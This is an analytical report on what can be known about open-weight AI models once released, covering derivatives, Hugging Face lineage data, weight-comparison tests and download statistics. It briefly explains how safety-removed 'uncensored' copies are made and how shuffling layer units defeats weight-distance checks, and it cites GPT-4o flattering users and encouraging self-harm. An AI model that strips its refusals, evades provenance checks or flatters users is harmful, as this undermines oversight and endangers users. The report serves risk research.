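# Open-weight AI models after release: modified copies, local use and what can be known about them

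## What a developer can and cannot see once model weights are public

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a language model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights, a description of the model's architecture and ordinary software can run the model on a large enough computer. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most of these models, which people often call "open source", are more accurately described as open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because the developer usually keeps the training data and training code private. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers controlled by the developer or a partner, and users send their requests there.

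Once a developer has published weights, it cannot take them back or see most of what people do with them. This makes it hard to tell whether open releases cause harm, and how much. Researchers instead use public records of which model came from which, download counts, traffic at companies that host models, and scans for exposed servers. How well these can substitute for a closed model's usage logs depends first on what such logs contain.

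### What the logs of a closed model contain

A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can record the account, time, request and reply each time someone uses it. This record supports most of the control the developer has after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a copy that someone has already downloaded.

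*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares a closed and an open-weight model from OpenAI. After the company updated GPT-4o, the closed model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for users of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public site for uploading and downloading models. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but every user would have to choose to switch.

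Logs also have gaps. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on workshops that staff at the US standards agency NIST held with about 200 outside experts, and on their review of 87 papers on the subject. It discusses Clio, a tool Anthropic's researchers use to study patterns across many conversations. Clio's designers concede that it cannot settle what a user intended, and that chat data do not reveal the full effects of AI on society. A log may contain a request for a persuasive email to a pensioner, but it will not show whether the pensioner lost any money. Privacy law and promises to business customers also limit what a developer may share with outsiders. So the substitutes for logs should be judged against something like a complete count of requests, a fairly good view of their content, and a poor view of their consequences.

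### Fine-tunes, adapters and other derivatives

People who download a model often change it before they use it or pass it on. Any model they make from another is a derivative. The model they started from is its base model, even if the developer had already tuned it for chat.

A *fine-tune* is a copy of a model that someone has trained further on new data. A law firm might make one using a few thousand annotated contracts.

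An *adapter* is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when the user loads the two together, without altering the original weights. An adapter for an image model might make every picture look like a watercolour. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), expresses the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA of rank 16 represents the change to it with two tables of 4,096 by 16, which hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. Files this small are cheap to make and easy to share, but they do nothing without the base model.

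A *quantized copy* is the same model with its weights rounded so that each takes fewer bits. Google's 4-bit version of Gemma 3 is an example. A *merge* combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives the example of a merge of InfinityRP-v1-7B and Layla, a variant of Mistral 7B.

The last kind, the *safety-removed model*, is a derivative that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Uploaders often label it "uncensored" or "abliterated". It can be made by fine-tuning a chat model on examples in which the assistant complies with every request, or by editing the weights directly. Hugging Face has no separate category for it. The hub recognises four relations between a model and its base (fine-tune, adapter, quantized copy and merge) and relies on the uploader to name the base. A safety-removed model therefore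 appears under one of those four and can be identified there only by its name or description. A model without such a label may also have weakened refusals, because training on harmless data can reduce them unintentionally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the accident risks of open release. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

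People also build on each other's changes. One person strips the refusals from a chat model, a second quantizes the result, and a third downloads it without knowing how to do either. Tse and colleagues observe that a single skilled team can supply many ordinary users in this way. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute models, and who now influence much of what typical users can run, so many users never get their copy from the developer.

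### Why quantized copies reach home computers

Quantization matters here because it decides where a model can run, and so whether anyone but the user can watch it. The arithmetic is short. A model with 27 billion parameters, at 16 bits each and 8 bits to the byte, needs

27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB.

At 4 bits each it needs

27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 billion bytes, or 13.5 GB.

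The largest Gemma 3 model has this size. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) gives 14.1 GB for its 4-bit version, slightly more than simple arithmetic gives. The excess is probably due to the scaling factors that quantized files generally also contain, which turn the rounded values back into usable ones. The 54 GB version needs a data-centre processor such as Nvidia's H100, while the 4-bit version fits on an RTX 3090, a desktop gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

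Running a model takes more memory than loading it because the computer must also hold a working record of the conversation. The University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* puts the 4-bit model at 17.6 GB with a conversation of about 4,000 tokens, the units of text (often pieces of words) that a language model reads and writes. At 32,000 tokens it needs 27.4 GB, which no longer fits on the 24 GB card. A home user can therefore run the model for short exchanges but would struggle to give it a long document. Rounding also reduces the model's quality somewhat. Google limits this loss by simulating the rounding during the last part of training, but other people publish quantized copies made without that step.

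Smaller models run on less powerful hardware. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 takes 6.6 GB at 4 bits and runs on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* reports that by June 2026 a phone version of the smallest Gemma 4 model needed about 1 GB. Local runners such as Ollama and LM Studio let users download a model and run it on their own machines without any programming.

The largest open-weight models need far more memory. A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 500 GB, more than the combined memory of twenty of those desktop cards. Most people who want such a model will use it through a hosting service, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access. Tse and colleagues argue that because serving and fine-tuning the biggest models takes money and expertise, the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors.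 Small models are the hardest to observe, while the most capable ones more often run where someone could in principle log their use.

### Who sees what

Six parties can notice something about an open-weight model after its release. One is the internet scanner, a researcher or company that probes public internet addresses for servers that respond.

| Observer | Does a copy exist? | Does it run? | What for? | What harm follows? |
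|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Public copies only | On its own service only | On its own service only | Mostly through others' reports |
| Hub | Copies on its own pages | No | Only what the uploader writes | Only through complaints |
| Hosting service | Copies it serves | Yes, request by request | Yes, if it keeps and reads the text | Rarely |
| Maker of a local runner | Copies fetched from its own library | Only if the software reports back | Normally no | No |
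| Internet scanner | Copies on exposed servers | The server answers; use is unclear | Seldom | No |
| Victim of misuse | Can rarely tell | Sees one result | Sees one case | Yes, in that case |

The "yes" entries have limits. A hosting service's customer is often another company with an app, so the host may know the app's account but nothing about the person using the app. A hub's download records show that a file was sent, but not that anyone loaded it. If somebody moves a copy from one private machine to another, none of the methods in the table would detect it, except possibly the one in the last row.

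A developer could learn more by combining download records, hosts' traffic data and victims' complaints, but these share no identifier that would link them. According to an earlier study quoted by Rao and colleagues, developers, hosts and providers each hold only partial information. The companies also have commercial and legal reasons not to share what they hold.

Technical methods could fill a few of the gaps. Developers can embed a hidden signal, called a watermark, that could later identify a model or its output, and researchers can compare the weights of two models to infer whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues find both kinds of method immature. Watermarks on output can become undetectable when people quantize, fine-tune or merge a model, as they often do with open models. Comparing weights across all of Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise tests, and existing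 methods do not handle merges. Even perfect results would mostly improve the table's first column, because knowing which model another descends from reveals little about how it is used.

### Exposure, and why a count of harms is not enough

The most important gap for safety is between the last column and the rest. A count of harmful events means little without the amount of use that produced it. Air-safety statisticians, for example, divide the number of crashes by the number of flights. The divisor is called the exposure, and for an AI model it could be people, hours or requests.

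Suppose investigators know of 50 frauds in which criminals used a particular open-weight model. (The numbers here are invented.) If *k* is the number of known events, *p* the share of all events that come to light, and *E* the exposure, then

rate of harm = *k* ÷ (*p* × *E*).

If 50 frauds involving a model are known, and between 1% and 50% of such frauds come to light, there have been between 100 and 5,000 in total. If people have sent the model between 5 million and 5 billion requests, the rate is between one fraud per 50 million requests and one per 1,000. The highest estimate is 50,000 times the lowest, and the 50 known cases don't narrow that range.

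The developer of a closed model knows *E* from its logs and can sample conversations to look for attempted misuse, though it must still guess how many attempts succeeded. For an open-weight model, *E* is unknown and *k* is unreliable. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours striking cases. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and some harms are spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual would notice them. Victims who report a fraud can seldom say which model wrote the message, so the event may never be counted for any model.

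A short list of known incidents is weak evidence that a model is safe, and a large number of safety-removed copies on a hub does little to show that it has hurt anyone. Without misuse rates, it is also hard to say whether one release did more damage than the last, or whether safety-removed models add much to what criminals could already do with other tools. Developers can still test what a model makes possible. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model before release by the most dangerous capability a well-resourced actor could bring out through fine-tuning. That seems sensible because release is irreversible, but the result is an estimate of what could happen and doesn't measure how often it does.

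### The part that developers do see

Many developers of open-weight models also sell access to them, and they can log those customers' use just as other hosted providers can. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider public through its own service, and only afterwards as downloadable weights. Tse and colleagues suggest using signs of abuse on comparable hosted systems to infer how people misuse downloaded copies. They also suggest monitoring publicly hosted derivatives and sharing warnings and incident reports across the industry. They accept that none of these measures closes the gap in what developers can see. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026 version) similarly lists more advanced monitoring after deployment among the research still to be done.

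A developer cannot reliably infer how everyone uses its model from how its own customers use it, because users choose where to run it. A hospital with confidential records has good reason to run the model on its own machines, and so does a fraudster who expects a hosted account to be shut down. The developer's traffic tends to under-represent both groups, and it is hard to say which it under-represents more. The developer's hosted service also normally keeps the model's refusals in place, so its logs contain little about how people use copies without them. The developer cannot estimate total use from its own figures either, because it does not know whether its customers account for half of all use or a hundredth.

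## Family trees: who built what on which model

Uploaders on Hugging Face publicly declare which parent model theirs was built from. These declarations are the easiest substitute for usage logs to obtain because no company has to cooperate. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used them in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* to map how the 1.86 million models then public on the hub descend from one another.

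### How a tree is built

Each model page on the hub carries machine-readable labels for details such as the licence, language and task. One label, "base_model", gives the parent and usually the kind of change. For example, the page of a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B carries the label "base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen1.5-72B". Laufer and colleagues collected every model's labels through the hub's programming interface and linked each listed parent to its child. These links form trees, each with a base model at the top that has no listed parent. Merges have two or more parents, so the researchers left them out of some analyses and kept only the first-listed parent in others.

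The family tree of IBM's language model granite-3.1 contains 147 models and spans five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies derive directly from IBM's model. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own, and one has far more than the other.

Many other trees are also wide and shallow, although a few lines run to nearly 40 generations. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a parent and its fine-tune, 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 chains of four. Each fine-tune in these trees has only one parent, so chains of the same length all end in different models. The counts therefore suggest that about 21% of fine-tunes with a declared parent also have a declared grandparent, and about 6% have a declared great-grandparent. The other 79% start directly from a model at the top of a tree.

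FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, has more models built directly on it than any other model on the hub. Totals for the whole hub therefore include add-ons for image styles as well as modified chatbots, and a rise in the number of derivatives does not necessarily mean that there are more modified language models.

### What children inherit

Laufer and colleagues wanted to know whether related models resemble each other. They turned each model's labels into a list of numbers, one per term, giving more weight to rare terms. For two such lists *v* and *w*, the similarity is

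(*v* · *w*) ÷ (|*v*| × |*w*|),

which is 1 when the two models have the same mix of terms and 0 when they share none. Members of a family scored higher than random pairs. More surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If each child differed from the parent by random changes, the opposite would happen, since two siblings would be separated by both sets of changes and a child and its parent by only one. The authors conclude that people tend to change a parent in the same direction.

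Some of this may come from the labels themselves. Two fine-tunes of one model both have a label naming that model as their parent, which the parent itself doesn't have, and they may share other labels added by the same training software. The measure also doesn't capture behaviour, so a model that refuses dangerous requests and one that answers them can have identical labels.

The licence labels are more revealing. The child has a different licence from its parent in about 48,000, or 15%, of the 320,065 parent–child pairs that the authors compared. They then looked for the ordering of the twenty most common licences that best fits these changes. The ordering they found fits 84% of the changes, compared with about half if the changes were random. It begins with Google's Gemma licence and two of Meta's Llama licences, which restrict use, and permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 come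 later.

Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement too, and it forbids some uses, including making pornography. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such terms, so someone who downloads the child may believe that no restrictions apply. Laufer and colleagues infer that the pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. But carelessness would produce much the same pattern, because uploaders who pick a familiar licence from a menu may never have read the parent's. A changed label also doesn't prove a breach, because the uploader may mean it to cover only the files they added.

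Many popular models have no clear licence. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the hub's most downloaded models and found that 31% of downloads in 2025 went to models with no documented licence, up from 17% in 2022 and earlier.

Descriptions also get shorter down the tree. About two thirds of models have a model card, the page where the uploader explains what the model is and how to use it. The median card has about 240 words, and a parent's card is on average roughly twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrase appears on fine-tunes and adapters but not on merges or quantized copies, so Laufer and colleagues suspect that training software writes it. Shorter descriptions make models with their safeguards removed harder to find.

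### Counts of Qwen's derivatives

Alibaba's Qwen is the largest family of language models on the hub, and published counts of its derivatives differ by a factor of two. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, counted 151,448, against 82,506 for Google's models. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a press statement the same month. The two series had already differed for months. A text about Alibaba Cloud published by the World Internet Conference (2025) gave over 170,000 in November 2025, and China Daily (2026) gave more than 180,000 in January. Hugging Face's count did not pass 170,000 until a year after Alibaba's did, according to a Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

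| Published | Hugging Face's count | Alibaba's claim or press figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | | over 170,000 |
| January 2026 | | over 180,000 |
| March 2026 | over 113,000, or over 200,000 with every model tagged "Qwen" | |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | over 300,000 |
| End of November 2026 | over 170,000 | |

Hugging Face's figures are consistent with each other. The August report puts growth at 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Over the 122 days from the start of August to the end of November, that would add 22,000 to 26,000 and bring the total to between 173,000 and 177,000. Alibaba's figures, in the right-hand column, rise by 120,000 in about seven months, or roughly 560 a day. Alibaba must be counting something broader, or counting in more places.

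In its March figures, Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. The larger count is close to the figure in the press two months earlier, which may have included tagged models too. A tag is weaker evidence of derivation than a declared parent, since a model can have a Qwen tag merely because it uses the same architecture.

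Another possibility is that one count includes only direct derivatives. Unsloth is a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train copies of other people's models. Hugging Face ranks it as the third-largest source of derivatives, and many of its copies are of Qwen. If somebody fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, the new model counts toward Unsloth's total by immediate parent but toward Qwen's by ancestry. Hugging Face lists Unsloth separately, so its figures probably go by immediate parent.

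Alibaba may also count derivatives hosted on other hubs. Its download total covers all platforms, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, whereas Hugging Face's figures leave out hubs such as China's ModelScope. Any of these counting rules, or a combination, could explain the gap, so a figure of 300,000 is believable but of little use unless readers know which rules were used.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count much more strictly. They include a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its parent is one of about 1,500 language models they track. They also exclude copies that uploaders have merely converted to formats such as GGUF and MLX, which people use to run models on their own machines. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then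 fell to 11%.

The 69% is a share of one month's new derivatives of tracked language models, so it can't be compared with the totals in the table. It is also a high point, since Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's usual share since May 2025 as 40% or more. The filter also misses some spam, and an odd result for June 2024 was mostly due to spam whose downloads exceeded the minimum.

Whether to drop converted copies depends on the question. Someone studying which models developers choose for new training work should drop them, because one popular model converted twenty times would otherwise look like twenty projects. But these copies are the most relevant files for studying what people run at home.

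### Which derivatives people download

A family tree gives every derivative the same weight, whether it has a million users or none. Longpre and colleagues weight models by downloads, combining parentage with Hugging Face's internal download records. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks between June 2020 and August 2025. This gave 2,875 models, which account for about half of all downloads. Four trained annotators read the models' documentation and recorded each model's parent and how its makers had changed it.

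Ordinary fine-tunes received 21% of the sample's downloads. Another 16% went to models made by continued pretraining, in which a developer resumes the original kind of training on a large body of new data. Quantized copies received 4%. People had changed some models a second time. In that second round, further pretraining accounted for 7% of downloads, adapters and similar light methods for 5%, and fine-tuning for 4%.

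The paper states that 7% of downloads go to models derived two or more times. This seems inconsistent with the second-round figures, which already add up to 16%. The 7% may refer to models with more than two rounds of changes, or the annotators may have given some models several labels. People download modified versions of modified versions in noticeable numbers, but the exact share is uncertain. The sample may also understate it because it includes only popular models, and a hobbyist's third-generation fine-tune is more likely to be among the hundreds of thousands of models that the annotators never examined.

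The figure for quantized copies is out of date for a different reason. It covers five years, and quantization became common only near the end of that period. Quantized models received 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Three accounts that mostly repackage other people's work (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

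### Missing and false parents

These family trees depend on what uploaders write. If someone leaves out the parent, the derivative looks like a new base model. Laufer and colleagues count only declared links, and they acknowledge that many related models have none. Even a careful developer can split a family by accident. Alibaba published Qwen1.5 in several sizes, which the paper treats as separate families because each size is its own base model. Longpre and colleagues used human annotators partly because the hub's labels often omit such details.

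An uploader can also name the wrong parent. A spammer might name a famous model to appear in more searches. An honest uploader who quantizes a stranger's fine-tune might name the famous original instead of the fine-tune, which leaves a generation out of the tree. The true share of fine-tunes that start from the top of a tree may therefore be lower than the 79% that appear to. Nobody has measured how often labels are false across the whole hub, and the labels alone are not enough to find out.

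### Recovering parentage from the weights

A researcher who has the weights of two models can compare them to check whether one was built from the other. A fine-tune begins as an exact copy of its parent, and further training usually changes the weights only a little. Two models trained from scratch begin with different random numbers, and their weights remain unrelated even if the developers used the same architecture and similar data.

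1. Compare the shapes. If two models have different numbers of layers, or layers of different widths, one is unlikely to be a simple fine-tune of the other.
2. Measure the distance between matching layers. For two tables of weights *A* and *B*, a common measure is ‖*A* − *B*‖ ÷ ‖*A*‖, where ‖*A*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a light fine-tune the result is close to 0. For unrelated layers of similar size it is about √2, or 1.41, because the squares of two independent sets of numbers simply add.
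3. Link the models that lie closest together, choosing the links that connect the whole family with the smallest total distance.
4. Decide which end of each link is the parent.

Suppose the distance between models *A* and *B* is 0.020, between *B* and *C* 0.010, and between *A* and *C* 0.022. The two shortest links put *B* in the middle. The third distance is consistent with this, because two unrelated changes made one after the other should give about √(0.020² + 0.010²) = 0.022. But *A* could be the grandparent of *C*, *C* could be the grandparent of *A*, or *B* could be the parent of both. Distance is the same in both directions, so these distances fit all three cases equally well.

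Upload dates often show which of two related models is the parent, though people sometimes publish a parent after its child. The weights offer a weaker clue. Laufer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with larger weights tended to be higher in the tree. Quantized copies are easier to place because they seldom have children and so usually belong at the end of a branch.

In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen combine the last two steps by searching for the tree of arrows with the smallest total penalty. Horwitz and colleagues later proposed an atlas of all public models in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025). According to Laufer and colleagues, that project supplied a dataset of 1.1 million models and drew graphs for certain families.

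The difference between two models' weights can also reveal how someone made the change. If someone trained a LoRA of rank 16 and added it to the original weights, subtracting the parent from the child leaves a table that is the product of two thin ones, which standard algebra can detect. If someone simply rounded the weights, each one differs from the original by at most half a rounding step.

Tests of whether two models are related at all have worked well. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Their method estimates how likely the observed similarity would be if developers had trained the two models independently, and it still worked after long fine-tuning. It doesn't determine which model is the parent or whether a third model came between them, and a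 family tree would need to show both. The study also covered only well-known models, a much tidier collection than a public hub.

Someone can deliberately defeat the simple distance measure by shuffling a layer's internal units, which have no natural order, and rearranging the next layer to match. The model then gives exactly the same answers, but the distance between the shuffled layers and the originals rises from 0 to nearly 1.41. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for such cases, which matches units by how they respond to input instead of by position. It still works after shuffling and can find shared parts in models of different sizes, but it no longer gives exact probabilities.

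Adapters and the merges that Casper and colleagues mention are hard to place in a family tree. An adapter file contains none of the parent's weights, so its shape can narrow down the possible parents but not identify the right one. If a developer trains a fresh model on another model's answers, the two models' weights have nothing in common, and only the outputs could reveal the connection.

The hub's 1.86 million models make about 1.7 trillion pairs, and comparing even one pair of large models means downloading tens of gigabytes. Checking the shapes of the weights first would rule out most pairs. It is more practical to compare one suspicious model with the 1,500 or so that Lambert and Brand track, which a small team could manage. For now, weight comparison is better suited to settling disputes about particular models than to correcting the hub's family trees.

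### What a published derivative proves

A declared parent with matching weights is good evidence that someone obtained the parent, changed it and published the result. But the trees contain no private derivatives. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own records has no reason to upload it, and a criminal group would have good reason to keep its model secret. The trees may also omit models that someone published and later withdrew. Longpre and colleagues could study only models that were still public when they collected their data. If the labels are accurate, a count of published derivatives is a minimum for the number that people have made, but nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

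The trees are an even weaker guide to use. In summer 2026, 85.6% of the public models on the hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to a Chinese article on Hugging Face's figures, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Many derivatives are probably experiments, and a student who tries ten training settings may upload ten models that nobody else ever uses. Qwen's 151,448 derivatives could therefore be the work of far fewer people, and counting them doesn't show how much people use the models, which we would need to know to calculate a rate from the known harms.

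The task label comes closest to describing a model's purpose, but its most common value, "text generation", would apply equally to a customer-service assistant and a tool for writing fraudulent emails.

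## Download counts on Hugging Face and what they measure

Hugging Face displays a download count on model pages, and this is the usual measure of an open-weight model's popularity. Longpre and colleagues released the fullest record of these counts, which covers weekly downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Their paper's abstract gives a total of 2.2 billion downloads, while its introduction gives 1.7 billion for the whole hub and doesn't explain the difference. How well either total measures use depends on what the hub counts as a download.

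### Which requests count

A model repository may hold dozens of files, because developers split the weights of large models into parts and often publish them in several formats. If Hugging Face counted every file, one person downloading one model could add 30 to its download count. To avoid this, Hugging Face counts only requests for certain "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. By default these are config.json, a short text file that describes the model's architecture, and three similar settings files. The makers of a software library can choose different files for models in their own format.

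The hub counts downloads differently for two kinds of model that matter for misuse. Quantized copies for home computers usually come as GGUF files, each of which is a complete model, so the hub counts each file separately. Someone who downloads a whole repository of eight GGUF files adds eight downloads. For image models made for the diffusers library, the hub counts requests for an index file that the library loads. It also counts downloads of weight files in the repository's top folder, which covers people who download an adapter by hand.

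Both GET and HEAD requests for a query file add to the count. A GET request retrieves the file itself. A HEAD request retrieves only details such as its size or version, which software can use to check whether a stored copy is up to date. A download can therefore be counted even if no weights are transferred. If someone fetches the weights without requesting a query file, the hub doesn't count a download. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* gives this as a reason an uploader may see a count of zero.

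Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the public download counts for models don't combine repeated requests from the same user. For datasets, however, all files fetched from one internet address within five minutes count as a single download, according to *Datasets Download Stats*.

These rules produce odd results. Software projects often run automated tests whenever a programmer changes the code, and a test may run on a fresh machine that has to download the model again. The table compares such a system with two other users over 30 days.

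| Who fetches the model | Public count | One download per user per day | People who use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test system, 50 times a day | 1,500 | 30 | 0 |
| A firm, once, to serve a million customers | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| A hobbyist who copies eight GGUF files | 8 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets about 3 million downloads a month. That count could come from three million people downloading it once each or from 2,000 automated systems downloading it 50 times a day. The true mix is presumably somewhere in between, but the public count doesn't show where.

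### How Longpre and colleagues cleaned the data

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to remove some of this repetition, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. In the table, this rule reduces the test system's count from 1,500 to 30, which is still 30 times the firm's.

The correction is only as accurate as the hub's identification of users. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, Yacine Jernite (posting as yjernite), a co-author of the study who works at Hugging Face, lists complications that include virtual machines without a fixed address and VPNs, which hide a user's own address. A test system that starts on a new cloud machine each time might be counted as 50 users, and an office of 500 people behind one address might be counted as one. Jernite advises researchers to treat the counts as a noisy variable and to allow for this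 when they present findings.

Removing repeat downloads appears to change the results a great deal. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduced a table, drawn from the same project, in which Chinese developers had 2.7 billion downloads of popular new models, or 44.2%. The paper puts their share of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025 at 17.1%. The Decoder's figures imply a total of about 6.1 billion downloads, nearly three times the paper's five-year total, so they are probably raw counts from the project's public dashboard. The paper, however, describes the dashboard's results as only "slightly different".

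| Developers | Share in The Decoder's table | Share in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| China | 44.2% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Unaffiliated users | 13.9% | 33.8% |

China leads the United States in both columns, but unaffiliated users have the largest share in the paper's column and a much smaller share in the other. This difference is probably because automated systems repeatedly fetch small language models from large companies, whereas people download hobbyists' models by hand. The two columns may also cover slightly different periods.

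The second correction dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total, on the grounds that hardly anyone except its developer had used it. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models then on the hub but only 2.4% of downloads. If 2.2 billion is the total that remained, the dropped models averaged about 50 downloads each. The cut makes sense in a study of market power but would be riskier in a study of misuse, because a criminal group needs to download a model only once.

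Even after these steps, models from before 2023 had a suspiciously large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues blame old software that keeps loading models without really using them. Their example is OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022. Automated tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models on servers, download OPT-125M, so each change to vLLM can add to the model's count, although few people have any use for the model itself.

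They therefore counted a download only if it happened within a year of the model's creation. They argue that better or more efficient versions usually appear well before then. For OPT-125M, the filter removes all test traffic after the first year but keeps any from before that. It also removes real use of older models, which may continue because someone who has built a working product or fraud scheme on an old model may see no reason to switch. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came out in July 2024 and had 152.4 million downloads by May 2026, but the filter would exclude all those after July 2025.

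The researchers also had to decide who gets credit when someone downloads a derivative. In the year to August 2025, the repackager lmstudio-community had 16.4% of downloads of new models, more than any developer. Alibaba's Qwen account had 4.6%. Some of the paper's analyses instead credit a derivative's downloads to the developer of its base model, which would raise Qwen's share. Both methods are reasonable, but they can rank developers differently.

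Longpre and colleagues call their cleaned data the most accurate estimate of open-model use available, but still an imperfect proxy. They recommend it for broad trends and relative popularity. The data can show one model gaining on another, but not how many people use either.

### The ATOM Report and its Relative Adoption Metric

Lambert and Brand track a narrower set of models, covering only language models released after ChatGPT and leaving out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Hugging Face gave them monthly download histories for six major developers, beginning in November 2023. Since July 2025 they have also recorded each model's running download total every day and calculated new downloads by subtraction.

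The older data contained large unexplained spikes, so they applied an outlier test based on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of a model's daily counts. In the usual form of this test, with a multiplier of 2.5, a day is an outlier if its count exceeds

*Q*₃ + 2.5 × (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁),

where a quarter of days fall below *Q*₁ and a quarter above *Q*₃. Suppose a model has between 8,000 and 12,000 downloads on the middle half of days. The limit is then 12,000 + 2.5 × 4,000 = 22,000, and the test would flag a day with 300,000.

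Lambert and Brand filtered spikes out of the download history up to 10 July 2025, but not out of the data they added from August onwards. Their main finding is that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, just as the method changed. Unfiltered spikes may have exaggerated the later gap, which reached 428 million downloads by March 2026. Chinese models probably did take the lead, since Longpre and colleagues also put China ahead of the United States after removing repeated downloads.

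The subtraction method has another weakness, because the hub's running totals sometimes fall. Users reported this for several public models in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. One reply suggests treating a fall as a revision to the counter, though nobody outside Hugging Face can tell what caused it. The company might have removed spam retroactively, a complication on yjernite's list. A sudden drop in a model's download rate may therefore reflect a change in counting rather than in use.

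Lambert and Brand list several limits of download counts. The counts miss models that people get from other hubs. They can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and run it at large scale, and cloud providers may keep their own copies. Bots and automated tests inflate the counts, especially for small models. A small model with a new architecture may attract extra downloads because programmers use it in tests to stand in for every model of that type.

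They nevertheless find that downloads correlate strongly with all the other usage data available. Their own figures include some exceptions. Meta's Llama models, for example, had the second-highest total in March 2026, at 476 million, although months earlier they had dropped out of the ten most used open models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to hosting companies. A running total includes old downloads, so it is a poor guide to what people use now.

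Raw totals also favour small models, which are cheap to run and easy to put in automated tests. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. To compare models of different sizes, they devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) ÷ *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*).

Here *D* is the number of downloads that model *m* has *t* days after its release, and *b* is one of seven size classes. *C*₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count among 20 heavily downloaded models in that class, each counted *t* days after its own release. Tenth place was chosen because a single hit can multiply the average but has little effect on the middle of the ranking. A score above 1 means that the new model is ahead of that benchmark.

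Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after its release in February 2026. The cutoff for models with 1 to 5 billion parameters was 500,000, so its score was

2,400,000 ÷ 500,000 = 4.8.

The much larger Qwen3.5-397B had slightly fewer downloads at the same age, 2.2 million, but scored 10.1 because few models of its size get that many. The cutoff for its size class was only about 218,000.

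RAM can also cancel out some automated traffic. If tests and bots triple the download count of every model in a size class, the numerator and denominator both triple and the score stays the same. But if that traffic is concentrated on one new model, the model's score rises with its count, and the formula can't distinguish the two cases.

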